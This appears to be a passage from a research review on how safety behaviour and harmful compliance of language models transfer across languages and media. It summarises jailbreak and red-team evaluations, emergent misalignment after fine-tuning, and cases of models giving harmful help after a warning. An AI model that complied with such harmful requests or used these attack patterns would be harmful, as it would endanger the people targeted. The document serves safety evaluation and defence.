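Hindi training made Llama more compliant in English and less compliant in Hindi. Qwen3 0.6B became less compliant throughout, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so the training probably damaged the model rather than making it safer.

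A low starting point makes some of the increases look larger. Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Portuguese more than tripled after Portuguese training, while its compliance in English roughly doubled after English training. The increases were closer in percentage points, at 43 for Portuguese and 35 for English. The models may also have become better at the training language, which can raise compliance by itself.

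General ability scores did not reliably show whether a model had become more compliant. On a short version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma 3 1B tended to score higher as it became more compliant, while Llama 3.2 1B tended to score lower. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model's refusal direction, but this was no more reliable. In five of the six models, English training moved this direction furthest, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rates.

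The researchers used a fairly aggressive training setting. A gentler one reduced some of the changes but didn't prevent them. Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%. A smaller check on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters also found that the effects differed between English and Hindi. The Irish results are less reliable because reviewers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

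### If the only check is in English

Suppose a company fine-tunes a released model on Portuguese customer-service conversations, then tests it with harmful requests in English. If the model behaves like Gemma 3 4B, it will pass, even though its compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese has quadrupled. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing in several languages and taking extra care with small models. The company also needs the model's compliance rate in each language from before the fine-tuning, because the released model's safety record in English is a poor guide to its behaviour in other languages.

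A test for emergent misalignment needs ordinary questions as well as harmful requests, including some questions that apply the training task to different topics. When Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard jailbreak test, they saw no strong sign of a problem, because emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to innocent questions.

Results also depend on how testers classify the answers. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a preliminary report by volunteers, describes giving Tiny Aya harmful prompts that mixed languages, such as English and Hindi, within a sentence. Before further training, the model refused 66% of them. In about 30% of cases it was confused, answering in the wrong language, translating the prompt or writing something incoherent. Sorting answers only into safe and unsafe would have counted both groups as safe, for a total of 96%. After harmful fine-tuning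 in English, about 44–45% of the answers were confused, and these could become harmful if the model got better at reading mixed languages.

Stopping training earlier can help prevent emergent misalignment. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found it in open models, they could stop before it appeared and still keep at least 90% of the skill they were training. They chose the stopping point by testing copies saved during training. A company that ran these tests only in English would know only that the chosen copy had passed in English. The experiments on repairing models through retraining also didn't test whether good examples in English restore a model's behaviour in Portuguese.

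## How well can transfer be predicted before deployment?

Few developers have the resources to test every language after every round of training, so it would help to predict the untested results. The difficulty depends on which results they already have. Filling a gap in a table of results is easiest. For example, a developer who has never given a certain model a certain request in Korean may still have that model's answers to other Korean requests and other models' answers to the same request. Predicting results in a new language is harder because the table contains nothing in that language. Predicting transfer between two new languages is harder still, and predicting a kind of behaviour that nobody has measured in any language is hardest.

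Much of this research starts from a transfer matrix, a table of how much training in each source language helps performance in each target language. For 24 languages it has 24 × 23 = 552 entries, one for each pairing of a source language with a different target language.

### Correlation and error

Researchers usually score predictions by correlation or by error. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the predicted and measured values follow a straight line. It runs from 1 for a perfect fit, through 0 for no relationship, to −1 for a perfect reversed one. Rank correlation compares only the orderings. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

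ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of languages and *d* is the difference between a language's predicted and measured ranks. It suits a developer choosing a source language to train on, because only the order matters for that choice.

The error in percentage points measures how far off a prediction is, which neither correlation does. A prediction of 70% for a model that scores 64% is off by six points. If a forecast puts every language's compliance rate 20 points too low, both correlations are still a perfect 1.

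### Reconstructing a transfer matrix

In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct part of ATLAS, a matrix of transfer scores between languages built from hundreds of pretraining runs. They described each of 24 languages by 387 features from linguistic databases, such as whether the language has articles or uses tone. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each transfer score from the two languages' features.

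They tested the predictor on each language in turn by hiding every score involving that language, training on the remaining scores, and predicting the hidden ones. The predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.705 with the ATLAS scores and accounted for 49% of their variation. When both languages in a pair were new to the predictor, the correlation fell to 0.405 and the predictions accounted for about 14% of the variation.

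The difference arises because the easier test is largely interpolation, or estimating a missing value from known values around it. When the researchers hid Korean, the training data still contained 44 scores for Japanese, covering transfer to and from each of the 22 other languages. The predictor could learn from these whether Japanese is generally a good or poor source, and apply that to Korean. When the researchers hid both Korean and Japanese, the predictor could use only the two languages' features.

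Hiding two languages at once gave 0.702, barely different from the headline result, but 88 of the 90 hidden scores still involve one known language, so this test is easier than it sounds. The stricter test, which counts only pairs of new languages, also left fewer scores to train on (about 350 instead of 506), which may explain part of the fall.

The predictor also needs good descriptions of the languages. Adding Telugu, Thai and Indonesian to the 24 languages raised the correlation for pairs of new languages from 0.405 to 0.514. Adding Central Kurdish as well, for which the main grammar database had only 8% of the features, lowered it to −0.012. A developer would most want predictions for languages with little data, and some of those are also poorly documented by linguists.

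The linguistic features may not have helped at all. Harmsen and colleagues compared them with a control that used only five basic facts about each language: its script, family, branch of the family, region and number of Wikipedia articles.

| How the researchers set up the comparison | Linguistic features | Five basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| All features, best settings chosen on the test results | 0.705 | 0.620 |
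| Five linguistic features at a time | 0.597 | 0.620 |
| All features, settings chosen without the hidden language | 0.580 | 0.571 |

With only 24 languages, the 95% interval for the 0.085 difference in the top row runs from −0.11 to 0.41. The advantage almost disappears in the bottom row, which is the fairest comparison because the settings in the top row were chosen for doing well on the same scores they were supposed to predict.

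A single similarity score for each language pair did much worse, with a correlation of 0.037. Perhaps the long list of features helps partly because it identifies the known language in each pair, so the predictor can use that language's results with other languages.

### Predicting a score in a new language

A developer may care more about how well a particular model will work in a language such as Marathi than about an abstract transfer score. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) measured this with school maths. It used 100 problem templates in each of 15 languages and 20 versions of each template, with different details such as names and numbers, for 30,000 problems in total. The underlying arithmetic was the same in every language, so differences in difficulty came from the language.

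Their formula predicts the log-odds that a model solves a problem:

log [ P / (1 − P) ] = model terms + language terms + interactions + leftovers

*P* is the probability of a correct answer. The model terms cover the model's size and whether it reasons before answering. The language terms include how many web pages exist in the language and how much its grammar differs from English. The interactions allow, for example, a lack of text to hurt small models more than large ones. The leftovers are differences between particular models, languages and problems that the other terms don't explain.

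Among the language terms, the amount of text mattered most, much as the frequency of objects in training did for CLIP. One standard deviation less text lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77, which would reduce a typical model's accuracy from 75% to 58%. One standard deviation more distance from English lowered them by 0.25, which would reduce accuracy from 75% to 70%. By the same formula, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

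The researchers then left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the other 14. They predicted a language's average score across models to within 3.2 points, and a given model's score in that language to within 5.98 points. Guessing the average would have missed by about 8.6 and 9.8 points, respectively. Testing the models on ten templates in the left-out language cut the errors to 2.38 and 4.19 points. Even a perfect formula would leave some error, because a score measured on 100 templates is uncertain by about 2.3 points.

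The formula's worst predictions were much further off. Apertus-70B, an open multilingual model, scored 23% in English, where the formula predicted 75%. English has more text than any other language in the study, so a developer would have had no reason to expect a low score based on the language. One possible cause is formatting, since an answer counted as wrong if the scoring program couldn't find it in the requested format. Several large models also fell well short of their predicted scores in Estonian.

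Adding the language features explained 92% of the variation in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models departed from those averages. A developer can therefore predict fairly well that Marathi will be harder than French, but not which model will do unexpectedly badly in Marathi. Testing a model on ten templates in a language helps because it measures that model's own performance in that language.

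### The best predictor depends on the task

Similarity inside the model is an obvious alternative to grammar databases because it reflects what that model has learned. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested five measures of this similarity on 12 African languages and three fairly small models. For each pair of languages, they trained a model on a task in one language and tested it in the other, for a total of 816 training runs. The tasks were recognising names, tagging parts of speech and classifying sentiment.

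The best measure was the cosine gap:

gap = average sim(sentence, its translation) − average sim(any sentence, any sentence in the other language)

Subtracting the second term matters because some models represent all sentences as fairly similar, whether or not they are translations. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the gap's rank correlation with transfer averaged 0.41. The average was about the same, 0.40, for a measure of how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation. CKA, which Zhou and colleagues used to compare separately trained models, averaged only 0.10. How similarly a model arranges sentences in two languages, as measured by CKA, therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how well a task will transfer between them.

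Pooling results from different models can hide a relationship that holds within each one. For recognising names, the rank correlation between the gap and transfer was 0.37 to 0.60 within each model, but −0.18 when Idris and colleagues combined all three. The pooled correlation was negative because the model with the largest average gap was also the worst at the task. Someone who used the gap to choose between models would therefore have picked the wrong one.

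None of the measures worked well for sentiment. The researchers had calculated them from formal sentences, but the sentiment test used tweets. They also did each training run only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be due to chance.

*Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025), a much broader study of 263 languages from 33 families, also found that the best predictor of transfer depends on the task. Similar syntax was the best predictor for part-of-speech tagging and for parsing, which works out how the words in a sentence relate. For topic classification with a simple model that counted short runs of letters, the best predictor was how many three-letter sequences the two datasets shared. This makes sense because such a model can only transfer what it learned about sequences that also occur in the other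 language.

Transfer also depended on whether the underlying model had been pretrained on the languages involved. When Blaschke and colleagues instead gave the topic classifier representations from mBERT, a multilingual model from Google, its accuracy in a new language averaged 68.3% if mBERT's pretraining had included both the source and target languages, 46.5% if it had included only the target, 36.1% if only the source, and 33.2% if neither. For a task nobody has studied, they suggest using the best predictor from a similar task, which they found relatively safe within their three tasks (tagging, parsing and topic classification). None of these closely resembles refusing a harmful request.

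### Transfer is not the same in both directions

If transfer between two languages is asymmetric, a measure of closeness that gives one number for the pair also can't accurately predict transfer in both directions. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026), in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, trained models to label the sentences of scientific abstracts as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.642 out of 1 when trained on Japanese and tested on Chinese, but 0.451 when trained on Chinese and tested on Japanese. A single prediction for both directions would be off by at least 0.095 for one of them.

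The closeness of two languages did not consistently predict transfer on this task. Similarity in how authors organised their abstracts predicted it weakly but more consistently. The Chinese abstracts, for example, almost never had a background section, so a model trained on them would get little practice at recognising one. Yamauchi and Katsurai suspect that the asymmetry reflects how well the model handles each language. The abstracts also came from different databases and fields, which may explain some of it.

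Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals can be just as lopsided between English and Latvian. A transfer matrix therefore needs a separately measured entry for each direction.

English had the highest average score as a source language in the part of ATLAS that Harmsen and colleagues used, but this partly reflects how much English text exists. After they adjusted for Wikipedia size, script, and the distance between languages in geography and ancestry, Marathi and Filipino ranked highest. The exact order changed between reruns, so the result is stronger evidence against assuming English is the best source than it is for choosing Marathi.

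### Closer alignment need not improve transfer

If similar representations cause better transfer, making them more similar should improve it. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this on XLM-R, a multilingual model with 270 million parameters. They trained copies of the model, each to represent translations alike in one of four language pairs. In one version, they then froze each copy, trained only a final layer on an English task, and tested it in nine other languages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the alignment training combined sentence-level and word-level objectives with ordinary prediction of missing words.

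| Languages aligned | Tagging parts of speech | Classifying sentences by topic |
|---|---|---|
| German and English | −3 | +13 |
| English and Kazakh | −1 | +10 |
| Japanese and Kazakh | −4 | +12 |
| Korean and Kazakh | −2 | +11 |

Each row describes one model with one fixed set of representations, so a single measure of alignment couldn't have predicted both the gain and the loss. The largest tagging gains, up to ten points, came from training only to predict missing words, with no explicit alignment.

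Veitsman and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the gradients for alignment and for the tasks were often almost at right angles. When they are, a small step that improves alignment has almost no effect on the task. Miao and colleagues used the same arithmetic for refusals in different languages.

The changes were much smaller, at most four points either way, when the researchers trained the whole model on the task. Alignment also clearly helped in Arivazhagan and colleagues' experiments, where it brought zero-shot translation level with pivoting, perhaps because a translation decoder takes the aligned encodings directly as input. Alignment may be worth measuring, but a developer would need to know from experience that it matters for the behaviour in question.

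### Can any of this predict refusals?

The best evidence on safety comes from Zhang and colleagues, who held out some of their results and used a formula from educational testing to predict whether each would be safe. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe result gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

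With a random fifth of the results hidden, the formula scored 0.939, compared with 0.894 for the best simple alternative. With a whole language hidden, it scored 0.875. With a whole family of models hidden, such as all the GPT configurations, it scored 0.834. In that case, a simple lookup based only on how often other models had responded safely to the same request in the same language did better, at 0.863. For developers testing a new model, earlier models' results on the same test may be the most useful guide.

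The AUC of 0.875 for a new language is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the formula can predict the compliance rate in that language. With no results from the language, the formula couldn't estimate how much difficulty the language adds, so it had to rely mainly on how safe each model is in general and how hard each request is to refuse. That can be enough to rank results correctly within a language. But the AUC would be the same if all the predictions were too optimistic to a similar degree, so a high AUC is compatible with a true compliance rate of 2% or 20%.

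The amount of text in a language, which predicted maths scores well, is now a poor guide to average safety. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a rerun of the MultiJail requests on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The rate of unsafe answers was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A formula in which safety always rises with the amount of text would even get the direction wrong for the Grok models that Zhang and colleagues found least safe in English. The amount of text may still matter for languages with very little of it, since none of these tests included languages like Bashkir and Tajik, in which Ivanova found that a model rarely refused.

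There is little evidence on whether the distance between languages predicts transfer. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety training transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. But in their experiments, training in English often worked better than training in the target language itself, so how well the model knows the source language can matter more than how closely the languages are related. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) argues that safety falls as the distance between languages grows, comparing its own results for Indian languages with another team's for European ones. It calls this comparison conceptual, and differences between the two teams' models and prompts could explain the gap in results.

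Similarity between internal representations has predicted some safety effects, including how far detoxification in English spreads to other languages and which models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Ivanova found that this similarity only partly predicts refusals.

### Forecasting a new kind of failure

All these predictions concern behaviour that researchers had already measured in other languages or models. Emergent misalignment was harder to foresee because nobody was looking for it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could read a fine-tuning dataset and predict how it would change a model. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. This gave them over 5,000 cases, and for each they recorded whether the failure became clearly more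 common.

Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked for the probability of a given failure, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers' own method reached 0.801. An AI auditor first reads the dataset, and a second step rates how strongly the data pushes towards that failure and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model showed it before fine-tuning. The test cases all came from the five most capable models and from datasets the method had not been trained on.

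The researchers also used the Brier score, which punishes overconfidence:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the failure increased and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. About 22% of the test failures increased, so always predicting 22% would score about 0.17. The new method scored 0.134. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases by risk almost as well as the new method, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that it scored 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

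This falls short of predicting a new kind of behaviour. The models and datasets were new to the method, but the 16 failures were not, and one of the four numbers it used was each failure's track record, which doesn't exist for a failure nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues propose hiding some kinds of failure while building the forecaster, to test whether it can still flag them. They also found that removing the training examples their method flagged often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Their cases covered different models, datasets and failures, but only one language.

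A forecast also has to be specific to a model, because most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code did not become consistently misaligned. Larger models were more susceptible, and after fine-tuning on medical data the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.90. A warning that a dataset is dangerous could therefore be correct for one model but not for a smaller one.

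In all of these studies, the results already existed when the researchers tested their predictions. Hiding the results from a predictor is a reasonable test, but a weaker one than recording a forecast before the experiment, because researchers can still adjust their method after seeing how well it does. Harmsen and colleagues' score, which fell from 0.705 to 0.580, shows how much such adjustment can inflate a result. In research on emergent misalignment, the closest thing to an advance forecast is Betley and colleagues' survey of experts, most of whom did not expect the result.

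### Why a good average can miss the worst pairing

Suppose a developer predicts compliance rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 20% for 20 languages. Testing then confirms 19 of the predictions exactly. The exception is the language with a predicted rate of 1%, where the model complies with 80% of harmful requests. The average error is 79/20, or just under four points, which is smaller than the error Enevoldsen and colleagues achieved with ten templates. The rank correlation is

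1 − (6 × 380) / (20 × 399) ≈ 0.71

The forecast ranked the most dangerous language as the safest, even though both scores look respectable. Such a forecast would be quite useful for choosing a source language or estimating how well a model works overall. For security, it could be worse than having no forecast, because an attacker needs only one language that works, and a developer relying on the forecast would have tested the most dangerous language last.

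A large miss also becomes more likely as the number of pairings grows. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of six points, the worst underestimate among 2,000 combinations of language and request would typically be about 20 points. Real errors can include extreme misses more often than a bell curve predicts. The 52-point miss for Apertus-70B came from only 768 combinations of model and language, and a bell curve with the study's typical error would almost never produce a miss that large among so few.

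Even when someone looks for the worst pairing, it is also hard to measure. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of Llama 3.1 8B in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, and its rates in the other languages ranged from 6.7% to 10.7%. One group of 25 prompts in Yoruba had a rate of 24%, more than twice the highest language average. That rate comes from only six unsafe responses, which a machine labelled and no Yoruba speaker checked. Even if every label is right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 43%. Choosing the highest of ten small groups also favours one whose rate was inflated by chance, so more responses in Yoruba are needed to tell a real weakness from a fluke.

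## What do current safety tests cover, and what have they found?

Forecasts can miss the most dangerous language, so models still need testing. Government AI institutes and similar offices from nine jurisdictions, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the European Union, pooled their language skills to test two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results.

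### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which anyone can download. The full English test had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. Some prompts were harmless, so an acceptability rate of 85% doesn't imply a compliance rate of 15%.

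Mean acceptability was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the published results don't identify which model received which score. Acceptability was generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, but stayed within roughly 10–15% of it. It was lower in Mandarin and Japanese too, so the gap wasn't limited to low-resource languages.

These averages don't show the large differences between kinds of harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. Jailbreaks make up 36% of the full test, so a model that handled 50% of them and 90% of everything else acceptably would score 76% overall. Protection was strongest for intellectual property in most languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single kind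 of harm.

On privacy, English unexpectedly did worse than other languages. Its acceptability rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference somewhat, since the best score is partly luck. But the English answers did have a recognisable fault. They opened with a warning and then gave help anyway. When asked how to discreetly find someone's address from their IP address, a model called this a breach of privacy and then outlined how to do it "for educational purposes".

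Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They ran the tests once in each language, although repeated trial runs in English and Japanese had given fairly consistent results. Most languages had few annotators. The jailbreak prompts also put the developer's instructions and the user's text in one message, which may have made it harder for the models to tell which to obey. Real products usually keep the two separate. The Cantonese test covered only privacy and intellectual property, so it couldn't reveal a weakness to jailbreaks.

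Translation also caused problems. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was harmless. Some answers could not be classified as safe or unsafe. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain woman's biological parent, a model produced confused Telugu followed by an English passage about the actress Reese Witherspoon. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

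The results are also older than their publication date suggests. Both models date from 2024, and a web page about the exercise, the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), first appeared in February 2025. The results are better evidence about how to run such a test than about how safe current models are.

### When another model does the grading

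Reading thousands of answers in ten languages is slow, so most large tests use a model as the grader. The institutes compared a model's grades with those of their annotators. The two disagreed at a rate of 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was no more than 5% in the other four languages, which included Swahili, so the amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

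The effect of disagreement on a score depends on its direction. If the grader wrongly accepts a share *w* of all answers and wrongly rejects a share *m*, then

disagreement = w + m

error in the score = w − m

The errors cancel if *w* and *m* are equal, but with 18.9% disagreement they could make the score up to 18.9 points too high or too low. In this exercise, disagreement most often arose when the grader accepted an answer that began with a warning and then shared harmful content. One such answer explained how to run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair and advised consulting a professional. These mistakes raise *w*, so the automated scores were probably too high.

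Suppose people would accept 85% of a model's English answers and 75% of its Japanese ones, and the grader disagrees with them on about 19% of the Japanese answers. If three-quarters of those disagreements are answers the grader wrongly accepts, it will score Japanese at about 84%, almost closing the gap with English. If all of them are, it will score Japanese at 94%, making the model look safer in Japanese than in English. In either case, the model's Japanese answers would be no safer.

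Vij and colleagues avoided this error in their headline figures by using the human labels. Those labels are imperfect too, because annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and different people judged different languages. Still, a multilingual score based only on an automated grader needs an error estimate for each language, because a grader that is 95% accurate in English may be much less accurate in Japanese.

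### Images in English and Spanish

The joint exercise used only text. Finding out whether language and medium affect each other requires testing every combination of the two. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) did this with 363 harmful scenarios in US English and Mexican Spanish, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. Human translators produced the Spanish prompts, and nine native speakers of each language rated the answers in that language from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5. An attack counted as successful if a rater scored the answer above 1.

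The table shows the success rates. The last column is the interaction, or how much more adding an image changes the result in Spanish than in English:

interaction = (Spanish with image − Spanish text) − (English with image − English text)

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image | Interaction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% | −1.1 |
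| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% | +0.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% | +7.3 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% | −3.0 |

Only Pixtral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, had a large interaction between language and image. Adding an image lowered the success rate of attacks on it by ten points in English but only three in Spanish. The interactions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were about a point or less. Claude's overall attack success rate also did not differ clearly between the languages, at 11.3% in English and 11.4% in Spanish.

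Language changed the ranking of the models more than the medium did. Pixtral was by far the most vulnerable in English, but Alibaba's Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. A company choosing between the two on English results would pick the more vulnerable one for its Spanish-speaking users. Stricter English-speaking raters could explain why Pixtral and GPT-5 scored lower in Spanish, but a uniform difference in strictness couldn't also make Qwen Omni score higher. The two panels of raters might still have differed in which kinds of answers they considered harmful.

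Ford and colleagues' central claim is that attacks relying on language become less effective in Spanish, while attacks using harmful images become more effective. The published figures support a weaker version. In English, the odds of success for role-play attacks were 3.2 times those for attacks that add distracting text. In Spanish, they were 1.5 times those for distracting-text attacks. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.45, which the paper reports as role-play's loss of effectiveness in Spanish. This ratio shows that role-play became less effective relative to distracting text, but doesn't by itself measure how much role-play's own success changed.

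The reported gain for harmful images, an odds ratio of 1.58, is apparently also relative, with text embedded in an image as the baseline. Across all four models, attacks with images succeeded 26.7% of the time in English and 22.6% in Spanish.

Their explanation is also doubtful. They argue that safety training relies mostly on English feedback, which tunes models to recognise the rhetoric of English jailbreaks. If so, role-play should work better in Spanish, where the model hasn't learned to recognise it. A simpler possibility is that role-play loses some of its force in translation, while a harmful image stays the same.

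The study also compares these models with their predecessors and reports that GPT's attack success rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%. However, the older figure is for English only, while the newer one averages English and Spanish. The newer rate for English alone is 18.1%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from adding Spanish to the average.

### Speech in five languages

*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models that accept spoken input. The test, RedVox, uses recordings of real people speaking English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Some requests were dangerous or criminal, and others invited the model to endorse a stereotype. The researchers used no jailbreaks because they wanted requests like those an ordinary user might make.

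The harmful content came in three versions. In the speech version, a person said, for example, "I want to buy an unregistered firearm", followed by the written message "Please tell me how." In the audio version, the whole request was written, accompanied by six seconds of silence, background noise or babbling voices. The text version had no audio.

Across all eight models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Voxtral, another Mistral model, gave unsafe answers 14% of the time in English and 28% in Spanish and French. Unsafe or borderline answers were significantly more common than in English in every other language except German, after adjusting for the model, the request and the medium.

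The next table gives the interactions between language and medium. Each number shows how much more adding audio raised the odds of an unsafe or borderline answer in that language than in English. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Language | Silence | Background noise | Babble | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.3 | 1.7* | 1.6* | 1.3 |
| German | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7* |
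| Italian | 1.3* | 1.4* | 1.3 | 1.8* |
| Spanish | 1.9* | 2.7* | 2.7* | 1.9* |

For example, suppose 5% of text-only answers are unsafe or borderline in both English and Spanish. In English, background noise multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the rate to about 7%. In Spanish, it multiplies them by 1.5 × 2.7, which raises the rate to about 18%. Someone who had tested only Spanish text and English audio would expect about 7% for Spanish audio too.

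All 16 interactions are above 1, so chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. The individual figures are less certain because the French and Spanish recordings in the released data came from only three people per language. Even a silent recording had a larger effect in Spanish and Italian than in English, so poor understanding of the speaker can't fully explain the pattern.

These figures pool all eight models, so they don't show which models had the interaction. A separate calculation compared the effect of the medium across models. Adding audio or speech raised the odds 2.4 to 5.9 times as much for Voxtral and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal as for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2. The effect for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was not significantly larger than for GPT-realtime-2. Qwen3-Omni was the most stable of the open models, and only one kind of audio raised its rate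 above its rate for text.

GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. That share was 16% in German. The model also misunderstood non-native speakers of English more often.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and Savoldi and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on 50 answers in each language. When it rated an answer safe, people agreed 97% of the time in English, 90% in Italian, 87% in German, 84% in French and 81% in Spanish. If this holds for the full data, the grader was more lenient outside English, and the true gap between languages is wider than reported. Most of its mistakes involved borderline answers. It rated a safe answer unsafe, or an unsafe one safe, in only four of the 250 answers checked.

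Tests with real voices are also hard to produce. Only half of the 52 researchers who recorded requests for RedVox agreed to let the team publish their data. In a later survey, 61.5% of participants said they were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves speaking harmful content, and many worried that someone would recognise their voice.

### What developers publish

Savoldi and colleagues also read the documentation of 38 models that take spoken instructions. Eleven described a safety test and named its languages, and only three of those (8% of the 38) had tested any language besides English. Phi-4-Multimodal was tested in the most languages, eight, yet in RedVox it still gave unsafe or borderline answers up to 44% of the time in its worst medium. For Gemini 3, which accepts speech, they found safety tests on text and images but none on speech.

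Developers of the most capable models publish much longer documents, called system cards or model cards, when they release a model. Recent examples are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Each company has since released newer models.

| Model | Harms and behaviours tested | How languages and media appear |
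|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Breaches of usage policy, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, bias, elections, misuse of agents, hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Languages and images each have a section among the capability tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Difficult real conversations, self-harm, violence, protections for under-18s, misuse of agents, jailbreaks about biology, violence and hacking | A separate set of harmful requests combines text with images |
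| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Breaches of content policy, tone of refusals, unjustified refusals | Text, "multiple languages" and images have separate safety scores |

The language benchmarks in Anthropic's capability chapter (GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE) measure how well Claude answers questions in many languages. A high score in Hindi, for example, shows that the model understands the language, but not whether it refuses harmful requests in it.

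Google's Gemini model cards report multilingual safety only as a change from the previous model. The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by 0.11 percentage points, but its unsafe rate could be 1% or 20%. Because the score is an average across languages, it could also hide a much larger change in one of them.

The table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* likewise has one row for multilingual safety and another for images, but none for an image paired with a non-English request. Ford and colleagues' results for Pixtral show why separate tests of languages and images can't establish whether a model is safe when the two are combined.

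The cards do report some other combinations. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on single requests and longer conversations, with and without the safety instructions it adds on its website, and found that the instructions helped in both. Results can differ between single requests and conversations. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations.

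OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra include a direct check of whether its training transfers to new attacks. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. If Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks in its training, it should have done badly on that half. OpenAI reports high refusal rates. It ran these tests without the filters it uses in its products, so the refusals came from the model itself.

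Another of OpenAI's tests gives an adaptive attacker several tries and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. This is much stricter than an average. If a model resists each attack 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of surviving 100 of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The same calculation applies if the 100 attempts are translations of one request into 100 languages, although results in related languages are unlikely to be independent.

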